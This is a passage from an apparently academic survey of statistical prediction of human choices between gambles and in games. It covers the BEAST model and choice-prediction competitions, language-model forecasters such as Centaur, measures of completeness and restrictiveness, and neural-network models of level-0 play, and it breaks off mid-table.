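The number can be the player's own payoff, the sum of both players' payoffs or the difference between them. The formula may not encode both payoffs in one number, such as writing payoffs of 3 and 7 as 37, because the second step could then recover them and do any calculation. A rule is non-strategic if it is elementary or combines a finite number of elementary rules. Examples include picking the action with the highest possible payoff, picking the one with the best worst case and aiming for the fairest outcome.

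Wright and Leyton-Brown also set two minimum conditions for strategic play. The player must sometimes change behaviour when only the opponent's payoffs change, and must favour any action that is better by a wide enough margin whatever the opponent does. They proved that no elementary rule meets both conditions. If the one number the rule uses for each cell is the player's own payoff, the rule can't respond to the opponent's payoffs. If that number also depends on the opponent's payoffs, it may not reflect how much better one action is for the player.

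Level 1 is also non-strategic by this definition if level 0 chooses at random, because a level-1 player only has to average their own payoffs for each action. Of the 55 people Costa-Gomes and Crawford could classify, 29 were level 1, and none of those 29 needed to know their partner's target. Much of the evidence for level-k models therefore comes from people who ignore their opponents' incentives, and only the smaller group at level 2 and above clearly reasons about what another person wants.

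The definition limits which rules can serve as level 0 but does not establish which of them people use. Researchers have since estimated level-0 behaviour from data instead of assuming it, sometimes with neural networks.

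## Statistical prediction of individual choices

Researchers have usually judged models of choice by how well they fit decisions people had already made, but a flexible model can do well by fitting chance patterns. Predicting choices on new problems is a harder test. Since 2015, several teams have tested models this way on choices between gambles, first in open competitions and then with machine learning on much larger datasets. They nearly always predict the share of people who choose each option, because single choices vary too much.

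### Measuring a forecast

Suppose 60% of a population would choose the riskier of two gambles, and a model predicts 50%. The model is off by 10 percentage points, so its squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. Researchers average this error over many problems to get the mean squared error. This number alone doesn't show whether a forecast is good, but it can be converted into the equivalent number of observations (ENO), which is the number of people whose choices you would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does.

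To calculate it, count a risky choice as 1 and a safe choice as 0, and let m be the true share of risky choices. Even someone who knows m can't say what the next person will do, and will have an average squared error of m(1 − m). A model that is off by d adds d² to this. The average of n people's choices is also off, by chance, which adds m(1 − m)/n. The two are equally good when

n = m(1 − m)/d²

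If 60% of people choose an option and a model's prediction is off by 10 points, the model's equivalent number of observations (ENO) is 0.24/0.01 = 24. With an error of 5 points, it would be 96. For a set of problems, researchers average the numerator and the denominator separately. They observe the share only in a sample, so they first subtract the sampling variance from the model's squared error.

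### The 2015 competition

By 2015 psychologists had a long list of departures from expected value and many separate models, each covering a few of them. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues chose 14 of the best-known departures, including the Allais, Ellsberg and St Petersburg paradoxes, and designed one type of task that could produce all of them. Each person chose between the same two options 25 times. People got no feedback on the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. One randomly selected choice counted for real money.

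All 14 departures from expected utility appeared, though most were weaker than in the original studies. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, 20% of people took the gamble. When the amounts were 3 and 4 shekels, 42% did. Feedback then reversed some of the patterns. The table shows the share who took the gamble.

| Options | Before feedback | Last five choices |
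|---|---|---|
| 4 at 80%, or 3 for certain | 42% | 65% |
| Losing 4 at 80%, or losing 3 for certain | 49% | 40% |

Choices involving rare events changed in the same way. Before feedback, 55% of people preferred a 1% chance of 101 and a 99% chance of 1 over a certain 2, which fits the overweighting of small probabilities in prospect theory. With feedback, only 29% preferred a 5% chance of 20 over a certain 1, and 64% preferred a 5% chance of losing 20 over a certain loss of 1. People who learn from experience act as if they underweight rare events.

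The organisers ran an experiment with 30 problems built around the 14 departures and 60 drawn at random, and published the results with their own baseline model in January 2015. They invited anyone to submit a model that predicted choices in 60 new problems better than the baseline. They ran the new experiment in April but withheld the results until the entries were in, so that nobody could fit a model to the new data.

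Researchers submitted 25 models. Three were versions of prospect theory, seven relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning, and 14 resembled the baseline. Variants of the baseline took at least the first 12 places. The best of the other entries, described in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), fed behavioural ideas into a learning algorithm. Its mean squared error, multiplied by 100, was 1.24, compared with 0.98 for the baseline and an average of 1.47 for all entries. An error of 0.98 means the baseline's predicted shares were typically about 10 percentage points from the observed ones.

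### How BEAST works

The baseline was called BEAST, for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It has no utility curve and no weighting function. A simulated person adds up three things for each option and takes the option with the higher total:

1. the best estimate of its expected value, which for a fully described gamble is the expected value itself
2. the average of one to three outcomes that the person imagines
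3. random noise, which is smaller when one option plainly dominates the other

The imagined outcomes come from four "sampling tools", one unbiased and three biased. The unbiased tool draws an outcome using the stated probabilities before any feedback, and afterwards draws the outcomes of one earlier trial. Of the biased tools, equal weighting treats every outcome as equally likely. The sign tool uses only whether the person wins or loses, so every gain counts as the same large amount. Pessimism uses each option's worst outcome, provided a gain is possible and the worst outcomes differ enough.

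For each imagined outcome, the chance of using one of the three biased tools is

β/(β + 1 + t^θ)

where t is the number of trials with feedback so far, and β and θ vary from person to person. With experience the biased tools fade and memories of past outcomes take over. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the published upper limits of these traits, including 7 for the standard deviation of the noise, 3 for the number of imagined outcomes and 2.6 for β. Each simulated person gets values at random between zero (or one, for the number of outcomes) and these limits.

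In a choice between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the gamble has an expected value of 3.2, so it starts with an advantage of 0.2. The table shows what each tool adds before feedback.

| Tool | What the person imagines | Gamble's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | The gamble pays 4 in 80% of draws | 0.2 |
| Equal weighting | The gamble pays 4 in half of draws | −1 |
| Sign | A win counts as 4, and so does the certain 3 | −0.8 |
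| Pessimism | The gamble pays 0 | −3 |

Suppose someone imagines two outcomes, one with the unbiased tool and one with pessimism. The first gives the gamble 4, 1 more than the other option, and the second gives it 0, 3 less than the other option. The average difference is −1, and adding the 0.2 makes it −0.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5, this person takes the gamble 41% of the time.

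With β at 1.3, the middle of its range, and two imagined outcomes, averaging over everything the person might imagine gives a 44% chance of taking the gamble. The actual figure was 42%. The predicted chance rises to 55% if the person has enough feedback to rely only on memories of past trials. There is a 64% chance that the gamble won in both of two remembered trials, in which case it looks better than a certain 3. In the experiment, 65% took the gamble by the end. The full model averages over thousands of simulated people with different traits.

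Small samples also explain why experience makes people neglect rare events. Someone who recalls three past trials has an 86% chance of recalling none in which a 5% event occurred. A 5% chance of 20 and a certain 1 have the same expected value, but most samples of three trials of the gamble contain only zeros, so the certain 1 usually looks better. If both amounts are losses, the gamble usually looks better.

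### The 2018 competition

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) describes a second competition, which widened the range of problems by letting both options have up to ten outcomes. Entrants had data on 210 problems. Several months after announcing the contest, the organisers drew 60 new problems and collected choices on them. They also published two baselines to beat. One was a version of BEAST, and the other was the model from *Psychological Forest* (Plonsky et al., 2017), which gave a machine-learning algorithm features based on BEAST's ideas, such as which option is more likely to pay better. Forty-six teams registered, and 20 models were submitted in time. Entrants who answered a survey had spent an average of 66 hours on their models.

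The winner, which used machine learning, had an ENO of 23.7. The best model without machine learning, a minor modification of BEAST, had 22.7, and the only entry without behavioural theory had 15.2. Since ENO is inversely proportional to squared error, the winner's squared error was only about 4% smaller than that of the modified BEAST. The squared error of the entry without theory was about 56% larger than the winner's.

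The winning model, BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting (GB), an algorithm that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by those before it. The model's inputs are the payoffs and probabilities, simple comparisons such as the difference in expected value, features based on BEAST's assumptions, and BEAST's own prediction.

Plonsky and colleagues then removed inputs from the winning model to see which ones affected its accuracy. They measured completeness, a scale on which random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model 100%. The full model scored 92.6%. Removing BEAST's prediction lowered the score to 82.8% and more than doubled the mean squared error, but the score hardly changed without the simple comparisons.

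They also compared older theories on choices between gambles with known odds and no feedback, the problems those theories were designed for. BEAST alone had an ENO of 15.24, and prospect theory with a logit choice rule had 7.24. The priority heuristic, in which people compare the worst outcomes first and consider the probabilities and best outcomes only if the worst outcomes are close, had 0.57, so its predictions were less accurate than a prediction made by asking one person.

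A rule that predicts the same choice for everybody will be inaccurate whenever people choose differently. For the choice between a certain payoff of 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the priority heuristic predicts that nobody gambles, because the worst outcomes differ by 3. When 42% gamble, its prediction matches the majority's choice but has an equivalent number of observations (ENO) of only 1.4.

The comparison put BEAST at a disadvantage, because the organisers had fitted the other models to this type of problem and BEAST to a wider set. Prospect theory's best-fitting loss-aversion coefficient was 1.14, far below the 2.25 estimated in 1992. The stakes were small, which seems to weaken loss aversion. In the 2015 experiments, 34% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing 50, but 49% did when the amount was 1.

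The same theories predict choices better as inputs to a learning algorithm than alone, so their scores as inputs are compared separately. A gradient-boosting model reached a completeness of 90% on these problems with BEAST's prediction as an input, and 67% with the next best input, a version of cumulative prospect theory.

All these scores are for predictions about groups. A separate track of the competition asked entrants to predict how each of 30 people would choose in five problems, given their choices in 25 others and other people's choices in all of them. The organisers' naive baseline assumed that each person would do what the average person did. None of the 12 submissions beat it, and the winning entry was nearly the same as the baseline. Knowing a person's choices in 25 problems apparently did little to help entrants predict that person's other choices when they already knew how other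 people chose.

### Where each model wins

In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) use the two contests to argue against prospect theory's assumptions that people understand and believe the stated odds and value each option separately. They think people instead doubt the description, use it to recall similar situations, and pick whatever worked best in those. They suggest that peer review kept researchers loyal to the older assumptions because reviewers favour work that shares theirs. Journal editors could counter this by accepting some papers on condition that the authors organise a prediction contest. Citations of prospect theory have kept rising since 2017. One defence of the theory is that it is meant for understanding, but Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan question what anyone can learn by understanding a model that predicts badly.

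BEAST's success is weaker evidence that people distrust the probabilities they are given than this suggests. Its first component, which gets a lot of weight, is the expected value calculated from those probabilities. The contests also favoured a theory of learning, because 20 of the 25 choices in each problem came with feedback. Feedback can't fully explain BEAST's success, though, since the model also beat prospect theory without it.

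Other experiments limit the claim more seriously. Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia had assembled data from 15 sets of experiments to compare 53 behavioural models. The gambles had at most two outcomes, and participants received no feedback. BEAST, without refitting, reached a completeness of 36%, while a version of cumulative prospect theory reached 93.8%. In many of these experiments people responded little to expected value, whereas BEAST assumes they care about it a great deal. Prospect theory was fitted to the data, so the gap exaggerates its superiority, but its predictions were still good.

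BEAST-GB did slightly better than either, at 94.8%, even though it used BEAST's bad predictions as an input. BEAST put the problems in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.82) but got the percentages wrong, and the algorithm could learn to correct them. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of this work, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for anchoring machine learning to theory even when the theory alone does badly.

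They also trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the 15 sets and tested it on the remaining one, with an average completeness of 85.3%. Some problems appeared in several sets, so choices in one experiment could be predicted from choices on the same problems in the others. BEAST-GB had 10% less error than this method, which none of the behavioural models beat. One laboratory's choice rates partly reflect the peculiarities of its sample, and a model trained on many problems averages some of these out.

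### Learning theories from data

The hybrid models might be predicting better only because data are scarce. With enough examples, an algorithm could perhaps learn everything BEAST contains. In 2021 Joshua Peterson, David Bourgin and colleagues published a test of this idea using choices13k, a collection of human choices on more than 13,000 problems. They recruited 14,711 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person made two blocks of five choices on each of 20 problems, for $0.75 plus a bonus.

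Peterson and colleagues trained a series of neural networks, each less restricted than the last. In the restricted networks, a logit rule turned the values of the two gambles into a predicted share of choices.

| Type of network | What it can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility curve | That people distort probabilities |
| Prospect theory | Any utility curve and any weighting curve | That the curves change between problems |
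| Value-based | Any value for a whole gamble | That the other gamble affects this value |
| Context-dependent | Any pattern in the pair of gambles | Nothing is ruled out |

This design tests an entire class of theories at once. If the best possible utility and weighting curves still predict badly, a new formula for the curves won't help. The context-dependent network predicted best, which implies that how people value a gamble depends on the alternatives. This dependence can lead to choices that violate transitivity as well as independence.

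The winning network is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues also built a readable approximation. It contains two utility curves and two probability-weighting curves, and a small network sets how much each curve counts in a given problem. If one gamble dominates the other, the model instead predicts a fixed share of choices for each gamble. Bartlett, Pirrone and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, present this as a theory discovered by machine learning, in which people mix strategies depending on features such as the largest and smallest outcomes and how much the outcomes vary.

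Theory still improved predictions on a dataset as large as choices13k, where BEAST-GB reached a completeness of 96.2%. After training on only 176 problems, its mean squared error was 0.0111, slightly below the 0.0113 of the context-dependent network trained on about 9,000. With the full data, removing BEAST's prediction made almost no difference, but also removing the features based on BEAST's assumptions raised the error from 0.0084 to 0.0092. So with enough examples, the algorithm could learn most, but not all, of what the theory contains.

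Another way to build some theory into a network is to train it first on choices simulated by a theoretical model. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to generate choices for a large number of made-up problems, trained a network to reproduce them, and then continued its training on real choices. The 2015 competition had too few problems to train a network from scratch, but enough for this method.

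### Noise in the large dataset

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether a network trained on choices13k could predict choices in the laboratory, as it should if it had learned how people choose in general. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, on problems that were not in the networks' training data.

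| Network | 2015 laboratory problems | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices13k | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Trained on the laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Trained on the laboratory data, with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Each network did well on the kind of data it was trained on and badly on the other. The datasets differed most clearly on problems where one gamble dominates the other. The share choosing the better gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, but between 62% and 97% in choices13k. Careless answers pull shares towards 50%, so Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were noisier.

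They tested this by adding noise to the laboratory network. Their model assumes that some people guess, and it multiplies the log-odds of everyone else's choices by a factor below 1, which moves the choice probabilities toward 50%. The best fit to choices13k had 27.6% of people guessing and a factor of 0.62. If 90% of laboratory participants would choose an option, the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Multiplying by 0.62 gives 1.36, which corresponds to 80%. With the guessers included, the predicted share is 0.724 × 80% + 0.276 × 50%, or about 72%.

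These two parameters closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the one trained on choices13k. Thomas and colleagues estimated both from choices13k, so this isn't a pure forecast, but two parameters are too few to fit thousands of problems individually. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in procedure, such as the shorter run of choices with feedback.

The result implies that a network can earn part of a high score on choices13k by predicting how often people don't pay attention. It also casts doubt on the fixed share that Peterson and colleagues' readable model predicts for dominated gambles, since that share partly reflects who took part. It doesn't show that context has no effect on valuations or that the laboratory is the correct standard. Laboratory participants also ignore instructions, and on one attention test they did worse than people on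 Mechanical Turk.

### Gambles and reasons in words

Language models let researchers use information that earlier methods had to leave out. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) replaced the numbers in 1,000 choice problems with verbal descriptions. In one problem, a sure payoff of 1 became an option that "may seem appealing for its consistency" but offers no surprisingly high rewards. The alternative, which paid 5 with probability 23% and 2 otherwise, became an option for people who enjoy the thrill of a larger gain. The second option is plainly better when the numbers are shown, but a sensible person could choose either one from the descriptions alone.

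About 31 people made each choice. The best forecasts came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, after further training on 900 of these problems and some numerical ones. Its mean squared error on 100 new problems was 0.0110. A method that used a language model to extract BEAST's features from the descriptions had an error of 0.0395. On numerical gambles, BEAST-GB had a lower error than GPT-4o, 0.0094 compared with 0.0104. People reading a description may not do anything like the mental sampling in BEAST, or the features may have been hard to extract from the text.

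Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used a language model to classify people's explanations of their own choices. They had 86 people make 20 choices between gambles for real money and write a few lines after each about how and why they chose. Sixteen of the choices came from the original work on prospect theory. The researchers listed 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the gamble with the better worst outcome or the one with the higher chance of winning, and wrote each reason both in words and as a formula that picks an option.

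The language model Qwen3 then rated its confidence that each reason appeared in each explanation. It typically found seven reasons per choice. In 95% of cases, the person had chosen the option that most of those reasons favoured. This shows that the model read the explanations competently, but it is not a forecast, because an explanation written after a choice usually reveals the choice.

The most common reasons people gave were avoiding a loss, a better chance of a good outcome and a better worst outcome. Expected value and regret were rarer, though they may be harder to put into words. The reasons depended much more on the problem than on the person. On average, two people's profiles of reasons shared 57% of their variance, while two problems' profiles shared only 23%. This evidence doesn't rely on choices13k, and it supports Peterson and colleagues' conclusion that people switch strategies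 between problems.

In their one real forecast, Fuławka and colleagues counted how often each reason appeared in one part of the data and used those frequencies to predict the choices in the rest. With separate frequencies for each problem, they predicted 76.3% of choices correctly, compared with 74.8% for prospect theory with the 1992 parameters. But the separate frequencies come from other people's explanations of the same problem, which nobody has for a new problem. With a single set of frequencies for all problems, accuracy fell to 65.1%, so prospect theory still does better on unseen gambles.

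### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to build a single model of human behaviour in all kinds of psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, covering memory, learning and planning as well as gambles, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's language model with 70 billion parameters, by continuing its training on this text. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes the resulting model, Centaur.

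Binz and colleagues left a tenth of the participants out of the training. Centaur gave the choices these people made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised cognitive models and 56% for Llama before fine-tuning. (These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily.) Because Centaur had trained on other people's choices in the same experiments, this test was easier than those in the competitions. Centaur also predicted behaviour better than the alternatives when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and in some kinds of experiment it had not trained on. Minitaur, a smaller version with 8 billion parameters, did well on experiments like those it had trained on but generalised less reliably to others.

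In these tests, Centaur predicts each choice after reading everything the person has done so far. This is easier than imitating a person by generating a whole sequence of choices. If people repeat their previous choice 90% of the time, a rule that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, even though it contains nothing about why people choose as they do. But if the rule generated the choices itself, it would repeat its first choice forever, unlike real people.

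In some experiments, Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices and found that it performed similarly to people. Later in 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues tested it as a replacement for human participants. They agreed that it predicts well, but found that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from human behaviour. A researcher who wants to try out an experiment on simulated people needs a model to generate realistic behaviour more than to predict well.

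Other psychologists object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in order, whereas people can recall about seven. Centaur predicts the results of ordinary memory experiments, but it would mislead anyone using it to learn how human memory works, because it reproduces the limit on human memory only in conditions like those in its training data.

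Centaur is better supported as an aid to explaining choices than as an explanation itself. Binz and colleagues gave a second language model the data from an experiment in which people chose between products using expert ratings, and asked it to describe how they chose. It answered that people count the favourable ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule predicted choices less well than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and saw that people weigh the number of favourable ratings and the experts' reliability together, instead of using reliability only to break ties. The corrected formula is understandable and predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

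Centaur's predictions there showed which errors were worth correcting, because a choice that no model can predict may just be noise. Peterson and colleagues had used neural networks similarly on choices13k. The method assumes that the large model's extra accuracy comes from how people think. The transfer tests on choices13k showed that some of it can come from how a particular group of participants behaved. A theorist who corrects a formula to match would then be building that group's carelessness into the theory.

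## Statistical prediction of play in games

To predict a choice between gambles, a researcher needs to know only the gambles and how people evaluate them. Play in a game also depends on what the players expect one another to do. Most forecasters study initial play, which is how people play a game the first time, before any feedback. They try to predict how many people will choose each action, and they test their models on games they did not use for fitting.

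### Completeness

Nobody can predict every choice correctly, because different people do different things in the same game. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model with the best prediction that the available information allows:

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − error of best possible rule)

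Suppose 70% of people choose action A in a game with two actions. With the squared error used for choices between gambles, a naive rule that predicts 50% has an error of 0.25, while predicting the true share gives the lowest possible error, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that predicts 64% has an error of 0.21 + 0.06² = 0.2136. It removes 0.0364 of the 0.04 that can be removed, so it is 91% complete, although it removes only 15% of the naive rule's error.

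Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible prediction error by predicting each person's answer from the average answer that other people gave to the same problem. This works only if many people faced each problem. Otherwise researchers use a machine-learning algorithm's error as the estimate, and if that error is higher than the true minimum, every model's completeness will be too high.

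By this measure, cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete in predicting how people value gambles, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 looks large. The best model of how people make up random-looking sequences, such as coin tosses, was only 24% complete. A theorist could therefore improve the sequence model a great deal with the same kinds of information, but would need other information, such as who is choosing, to improve much on prospect theory for those gambles. Completeness also depends on the problems tested, so a game model's score changes when researchers use a different set of games.

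### Restrictiveness and transfer

A flexible model can be nearly complete without capturing anything special about people. To check for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fit models to invented data. They generate random data sets that obey a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and find the version of the model that comes closest to each. Restrictiveness is the average, over all the invented data sets, of

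distance of the best-fitting version from the data / distance of the naive rule from the data

A model with a restrictiveness near 0 can fit almost anything, while one with a restrictiveness near 1 can fit little more than the naive rule can. Completeness is one minus the same ratio, computed on the real data. A good model scores highly on both measures.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested a three-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory on 50 gambles. It captured nearly all the predictable variation in people's valuations, but it also fitted invented valuations well, so its success with real people is less impressive than it looks. A version with only the two probability-weighting parameters did almost as well on the real data and was much more restrictive, meaning that it fitted the invented valuations much less well.

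Models of games did better on this test. Fudenberg and colleagues used 466 games in which each player has three actions. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model fitted real play much better than it fitted most invented patterns of play, which it fitted badly whatever the average number of reasoning steps. A logit level-1 model fitted real play better still and was also more restrictive, meaning that it fitted invented patterns less well. It assumes that all players respond as if their opponent chose at random, and that they make errors less often when those errors would lower their payoff more. Both models have one parameter but differ in restrictiveness, so counting parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. Combining the logit rule with the full hierarchy improved the fit only slightly and made the model much less restrictive.

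The result depends on which invented data count as plausible, so Fudenberg and colleagues suggest trying several kinds. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead changes the completeness score. The usual score uses the best-fitting parameter values. The alternative averages over all the predictions the theory allows, weighted by how likely the theory makes them, so a theory that allows many bad predictions scores lower.

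A model that captures something general should also predict data from new experiments. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tests whether models of how people value gambles do so. Machine-learning algorithms usually predicted better when the training and test data came from the same source, but expected utility and prospect theory predicted more reliably on data from a new source.

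### Five kinds of model on ten datasets

In 2017 Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models of initial play on data from ten earlier studies, covering 142 two-player games and almost 14,000 choices. They tested quantal response equilibrium, level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection and quantal level-k. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, adds payoff-sensitive errors to level-k reasoning and lets level-2 players misjudge how error-prone level-1 players are.

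Wright and Leyton-Brown divided the games into ten groups, fitted each model to nine of them and predicted choices in the tenth. They did this for every group, then repeated the procedure with nine other random divisions. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the choices people actually made.

Wright and Leyton-Brown could not compare Nash equilibrium directly with the other models, because in 82% of the games every equilibrium gave a probability of zero to some action that people chose. They therefore mixed the equilibrium prediction with random choice. The best mixture was more than half random, and it still predicted worse than all five other models on eight of the ten datasets.

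Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection predicted play better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy on some datasets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which combines quantal response with level-k reasoning, was the most accurate of the five models on the pooled data.

The fitted parameters of quantal level-k looked odd. Level-2 players seemed to think that level-1 players were much noisier than they really were. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players were responding to a mixture of level-1 and level-0 players, as in a cognitive hierarchy. They tried 29 variants and recommended one whose two parameters are the average number of reasoning steps and a sensitivity to payoffs shared by all players. This quantal cognitive hierarchy predicted play in new games slightly better than quantal level-k, which has five parameters.

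Each group of held-out games contained about 1,400 choices. The joint probability of these choices was about 10¹¹⁰ times higher under the two-parameter model than under random guessing, and about 10⁹⁰ times higher under the cognitive hierarchy without payoff-sensitive errors. For a typical choice, the gain in probability over random guessing was about 20% for the first model and 16% for the second, so the difference between the models is reliable but modest.

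The recommended model puts 33% of players at level 0. Most researchers who use level-k models assume that almost no one is at that level, so either many people play without thinking about their opponent or random choice is a poor description of what the least strategic players do. Testing on new games matters because, even among models with so few parameters, a model's rank on the data used to fit it matched its rank on new data only 45% of the time in the comparison.

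### Finding games that models get wrong

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, used machine learning to find what existing models miss. They predicted only the most common action in each game, starting with 86 laboratory games in which each player has three actions. The level-1 action was the most common in 72% of the games. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time, so level 1 is (0.72 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 58% complete.

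A decision tree, an algorithm that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, was right in 77% of games. Fudenberg and Liang looked at the nine games that the tree predicted correctly and level 1 did not. In one of them, the level-1 action gave 20, 30 or 100 points, depending on the opponent's action, for an average of 50. Another action gave 40, 40 or 60, for an average of 46.7, and 65% of people chose it. In all nine games, people preferred an action that was less risky and almost as good on average.

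Fudenberg and Liang therefore raised each payoff to a power α before averaging. With α = 0.625, the two actions are worth 10.9 and 11.0, so the model predicts the safer one. The change raised the model's accuracy on the laboratory games to 79%, higher than that of the tree that had led them to it.

The new model was right in 92% of 200 games with random payoffs. But random games tend to be simple, so Fudenberg and Liang built a harder set:

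1. They trained an algorithm to predict how many people would choose the action that the new model predicts.
2. They generated random games and discarded those in which it predicted more than half.
3. They continued until they had 200 games, and had 40 people on Mechanical Turk play each one.

In these games, the new model was right only 38% of the time. A simple decision tree fitted to the results suggested another rule, which is to look for a Nash equilibrium that is better for both players than every other equilibrium. In one game, the level-1 action had an average payoff of 57.3 and another action averaged 55, but if both players chose the latter, each would get 90, the highest payoff in the game. Of the 40 people, 72% chose that action.

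Neither rule worked in every game, so Fudenberg and Liang combined them. Their hybrid model uses a game's features to estimate how likely each rule is to be right, then predicts with the more likely one. The table shows how often each model predicted the most common action.

| Model | Laboratory games (86) | Designed games (200) | All games, including random (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
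| Level 1 | 72% | 36% | 64% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 38% | 68% |
| Equilibrium better for both | 38% | 65% | 56% |
| Hybrid | 82% | over 65% | 79% |

The hybrid gains most in games where one outcome is best for both players but doesn't involve the level-1 action. In 116 such games, the equilibrium rule was right 72% of the time and level 1 with risk aversion 22%. The table also shows that a model's accuracy depends heavily on how the games were chosen, since level 1 would look excellent if tested only on random games.

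### Neural networks and level 0

In 2016 Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet, a neural network for predicting initial play. It replaces the random level-0 player with a rule learned from data. The level-0 part of the network computes a series of new tables from the two players' payoff tables. Each cell of a new table is a weighted sum of the values in the same cell of earlier tables and the largest values in its row and column. The last tables give a probability for each action. Higher-level players then respond to level 0 and to one another. GameNet can handle games of any size, and the order in which the actions are listed makes no difference.

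GameNet predicted play much better than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with random level-0 players. Surprisingly, it did best with no levels above level 0. That could mean people don't reason about their opponents, or that the level-0 part of the network already captured that reasoning.

d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that it can. They found weights for which the level-0 part of GameNet does the following:

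1. It finds the column that contains the opponent's highest possible payoff.
2. It sets the player's own payoffs in every other column to zero.
3. It favours the row with the highest payoff in the column that is left.

This amounts to predicting what the opponent will do and choosing a good reply, which a level-0 player by definition does not do.

ElementaryNet prevents strategic reasoning in its level-0 part by first reducing the two payoffs in each cell to one number, a weighted sum with weights fitted to the data. If the weights are equal, payoffs of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) all become the same number. The rest of the network then has no information about which of these outcomes the player would prefer. The level-0 part is therefore an average of what Wright and Leyton-Brown call elementary rules. They had proved that such rules are non-strategic, so their average can't be strategic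 whatever the network's weights.

d'Eon and colleagues tested both networks on 366 games and 26,553 choices from twelve studies. They held back a fifth of the games for testing and repeated the exercise with 50 different splits. With higher levels added, the best versions of ElementaryNet and GameNet were statistically indistinguishable. Without them, ElementaryNet did worse than the quantal cognitive hierarchy with random level-0 players, which has only two parameters. This is good evidence that some people do reason about their opponents, and the restriction on level 0 cost nothing.

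The fitted models put more than 70% of players at level 0, compared with 33% when level-0 players are assumed to choose at random. Many of these players may still be thinking carefully, because a level-0 rule this flexible can describe careful play that doesn't involve predicting the opponent. When d'Eon and colleagues let the rule use only the player's own payoffs, the model did little better than the one with random level-0 players. So even people who don't predict their opponent's choice seem to consider the opponent's payoffs, for example by looking for a fair outcome or a large total.

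### A test on 2,416 games

All these comparisons used a few hundred games at most, many of which researchers had designed to make a point. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues generated a much larger set of games in which each player has two actions. They drew whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50 points at random, sorted the games into types by how each player ranks the outcomes, and limited the share of games in which a player has a dominant action. This produced 1,208 games, or 2,416 when each player's side counts separately.

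In December 2023, 4,673 people in the United States played 20 games each on Prolific, a website for paid research studies, for a total of 93,460 decisions. They had a new opponent in every game and got no feedback until the end. They earned $2 plus one cent for each point they scored in one randomly chosen game.

Zhu and colleagues excluded games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, so their data include nothing like matching pennies, the game that quantal response equilibrium was best known for explaining. Their games also had no losses, no repeated play and no more than two actions per player. With at most 50 cents at stake, some participants may have made little effort.

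Their basic model combines a fixed number of reasoning steps, the logit rule and risk aversion. One of their games shows why the number of steps matters. Your payoff comes first:

| | Other: C | Other: D |
|---|---|---|
| **You: A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **You: B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 player expects the other person to choose at random, so A is worth 23.5 on average and B 24.5, nearly a tie. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who prefers C because it is worth 11 on average and D only 4.5. Against C, B is worth 34 and A 17, so a level-2 player clearly prefers B.

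Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its completeness, on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs, with no theory built in, scores 100%. In some of the models, another neural network set certain parameters separately for each game.

| Model | Parameters set game by game | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | 22% |
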